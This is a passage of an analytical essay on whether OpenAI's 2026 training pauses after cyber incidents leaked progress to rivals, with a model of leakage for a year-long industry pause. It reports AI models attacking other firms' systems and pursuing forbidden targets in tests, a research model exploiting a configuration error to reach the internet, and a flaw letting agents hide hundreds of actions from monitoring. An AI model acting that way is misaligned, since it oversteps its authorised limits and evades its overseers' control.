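| After the July attack | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks later |
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| August | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and its release | September |
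| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks later, for the environments |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released |

OpenAI's announcement that it was slowing Astra may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest run was on hold. The company also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and later restored these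 abilities in a more restricted form.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then the largest run had restarted, but some small experimental runs were still on hold.

In a separate pause in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, and other reports put it on the 20th. Either way, the pause lasted less than a month. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

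OpenAI also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out almost two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises it as a frontier model that uses fewer tokens on demanding work. So by mid-November the company was training again and had a new flagship on sale.

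These holds were short. If the one on the largest run began in late July, it lasted about five weeks. Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, which is roughly 17 percent in five weeks. The holds also applied to one company's work and left its chips free for other training.

### What the holds were for

Anthropic's argument in February was about a company that stops because AI in general is getting too dangerous, whereas OpenAI stopped mainly because its own training was insecure. This difference matters a lot for leakage. If Google trains a stronger model while OpenAI repairs its test environments, the repairs still make OpenAI's models less likely to break into somebody's servers.

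OpenAI seems to have used some of the pause well. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before it resumed training. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

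The test results also improved. In simulations of the evaluation behind the July attack, OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and Astra's training differed in many ways, so the pause can't account for all of the improvement.

None of this required any action by a rival. But the leakage objection is about a pause meant to keep the world's most capable AI from advancing, and rivals matter a great deal to whether such a pause works.

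### What rivals released in the meantime

Other developers kept releasing models throughout.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Meta | Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model |
| 12 August | xAI | Grok 4.6 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first |

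All of these models would almost certainly have existed even if OpenAI had paused nothing. Meta and xAI released theirs within a week of OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, and a large model takes months to prepare, train and test. Opus 5.5 came out days before the news that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

A rival could have launched a finished model early to take advantage of OpenAI's trouble, which would be a small amount of leakage in timing. We can't check this without the companies' planned launch dates, which they don't publish. A model whose training began in response to the August holds would probably not reach customers before early 2027.

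Another test for leakage is whether OpenAI lost anything its rivals could use. A pause in training helps rivals only if customers, researchers or chips move to them, whereas a cut in oil output helps every other producer by raising the world price.

Public data on such moves are very thin. OpenAI's chips stayed in its data centres and were used for other work, and a company has no reason to give up a data centre over a five-week hold. Customers had little reason to leave, since a pause in training doesn't affect models already on sale. Investors don't seem to have been scared off either. In November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although it had delayed its stock market listing until the next year while Anthropic was days away from its own. Many things other than the pause could explain both the valuation and the delay.

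OpenAI lost little ground, if any. It said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Companies choose which benchmarks to advertise, and nobody knows how far ahead OpenAI would have been without the holds. Still, after stopping for some weeks, OpenAI was competing at the frontier again within two months, which nobody would have expected from Anthropic's reasoning in February. This is weaker evidence about the effects of a year-long pause.

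### Who would have to join a longer pause

By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both saying that the industry should slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general idea and promised to bring in outside evaluators too.

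This is more consistent with the February policy than it may seem. Amodei had not changed his mind about pausing unilaterally. Anthropic would, on its own, take the steps that required little sacrifice, and would wait for other developers before taking those that required more.

Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. On this view, companies will stop when they find a problem, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI stopped after its models had attacked other companies, and a company in a close race has a reason not to look too hard for the next problem.

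President Trump opposed slowing down, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His government agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject, but neither government agreed to any limits. Talking might eventually help each side believe that the other would stop, which matters in Roussel and colleagues' model.

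So a pause by all the leading developers was not close in 2026, but it is still worth working out how much leakage one would cause.

### A twelve-month pause

Suppose that all the leading developers stop improving their models for a year. The followers, who have not joined, carry on. Epoch AI's 2026 figure puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the leaders, and that will do for the followers here. Let

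- T be the length of the pause in months,
- g be the gap between leaders and followers in months, and
- v be the followers' speed, where 1 is the speed at which the leaders would have moved.

During the pause the followers make v × T months of progress. The first g months only bring them level with the leaders, so when the pause ends the best model in the world is vT − g months ahead of where it was at the start. Without the pause it would have been T months ahead. The share of the lost progress that the followers replace is therefore

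leakage rate = (vT − g) / T = v − g/T

or zero, if the followers have not caught up by the end. At full speed, followers make 12 months of progress in the year, spend four of them catching up and end eight months ahead. Eight out of 12 is 67 percent. At half speed they make six months of progress and end two months ahead, which is 17 percent.

| Length of the pause | Followers at full speed | Followers at half speed |
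|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 33% | 0% |
| 12 months | 67% | 17% |
| 24 months | 83% | 33% |

If the followers continue at full speed, any pause by the leaders longer than four months delays the best model by four months. If the followers go at half speed, a one-year pause delays it by 10 months and a two-year pause by 16.

The 67 percent falls within the range for an OECD oil tax, but the two numbers measure different things. Oil leakage counts only what outsiders add in response to the cut. In the AI example, what the followers would have done anyway also counts as replacement, because the harm is assumed to come from the most capable model in existence, whoever owns it. Rivals could therefore offset most of a long pause without speeding up, so the list of models released in August and September settles little.

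The formula also limits when Anthropic's argument applies. If a company pauses when its rivals are level with it, the gap is zero, and if they continue at full speed, leakage is 100 percent even for a one-week pause. A company three months ahead can pause for three months without any leakage. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead roughly fits the formula.

The four-month gap is probably wrong for some pauses. If xAI or Meta stayed out of a pause, the followers would start less than four months behind, and leakage would be higher. For a pause by American developers alone, Scher and colleagues guessed that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up, which gives 50 percent leakage at full speed and none at half speed. The calculation also assumes that progress can be measured on a single scale. An open-weight model may match a leading model on popular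 tests but be much worse at long and unfamiliar tasks, in which case the real gap is wider.

### How much do followers learn from leaders?

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about v, the speed of the followers once nobody is ahead of them. Following is easier than leading because a follower knows that a thing is possible, can read about some of the methods, and can copy the leader's model by distillation.

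But distillation mostly helps followers catch up, and if the leaders stop, the followers have nothing better to copy once they draw level. So a more realistic version of the example might have the followers move at full speed for four months, until they draw level, and at half speed for the other eight. They would end four months ahead, and leakage would be 33 percent.

The companies evidently think that copying matters. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its protection against distillation for GPT-6.2. In 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to guard its less capable models against distillation, on the grounds that they were not yet dangerous, but said that it remained a concern for stronger models. These precautions are evidence that followers gain something from copying, but they don't show how much. Better protection also slows followers down before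 a pause, which widens the gap between them and the leaders.

Some followers may speed up. Leaders who stop training for a year will order fewer chips, so followers could buy more. Engineers who want to build larger models may leave for a company that is still building them. If these effects made the followers a quarter faster than the leaders would have been, leakage in a one-year pause would be 92 percent. American export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to speed up, though.

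The half-speed figure is an assumption, and the true figure could be well above or below it. One could estimate it roughly by comparing how long open-weight developers took to match abilities the leaders sold to the public with how long they took to match abilities the leaders kept private. If the private abilities took twice as long to match, half speed would be about right.
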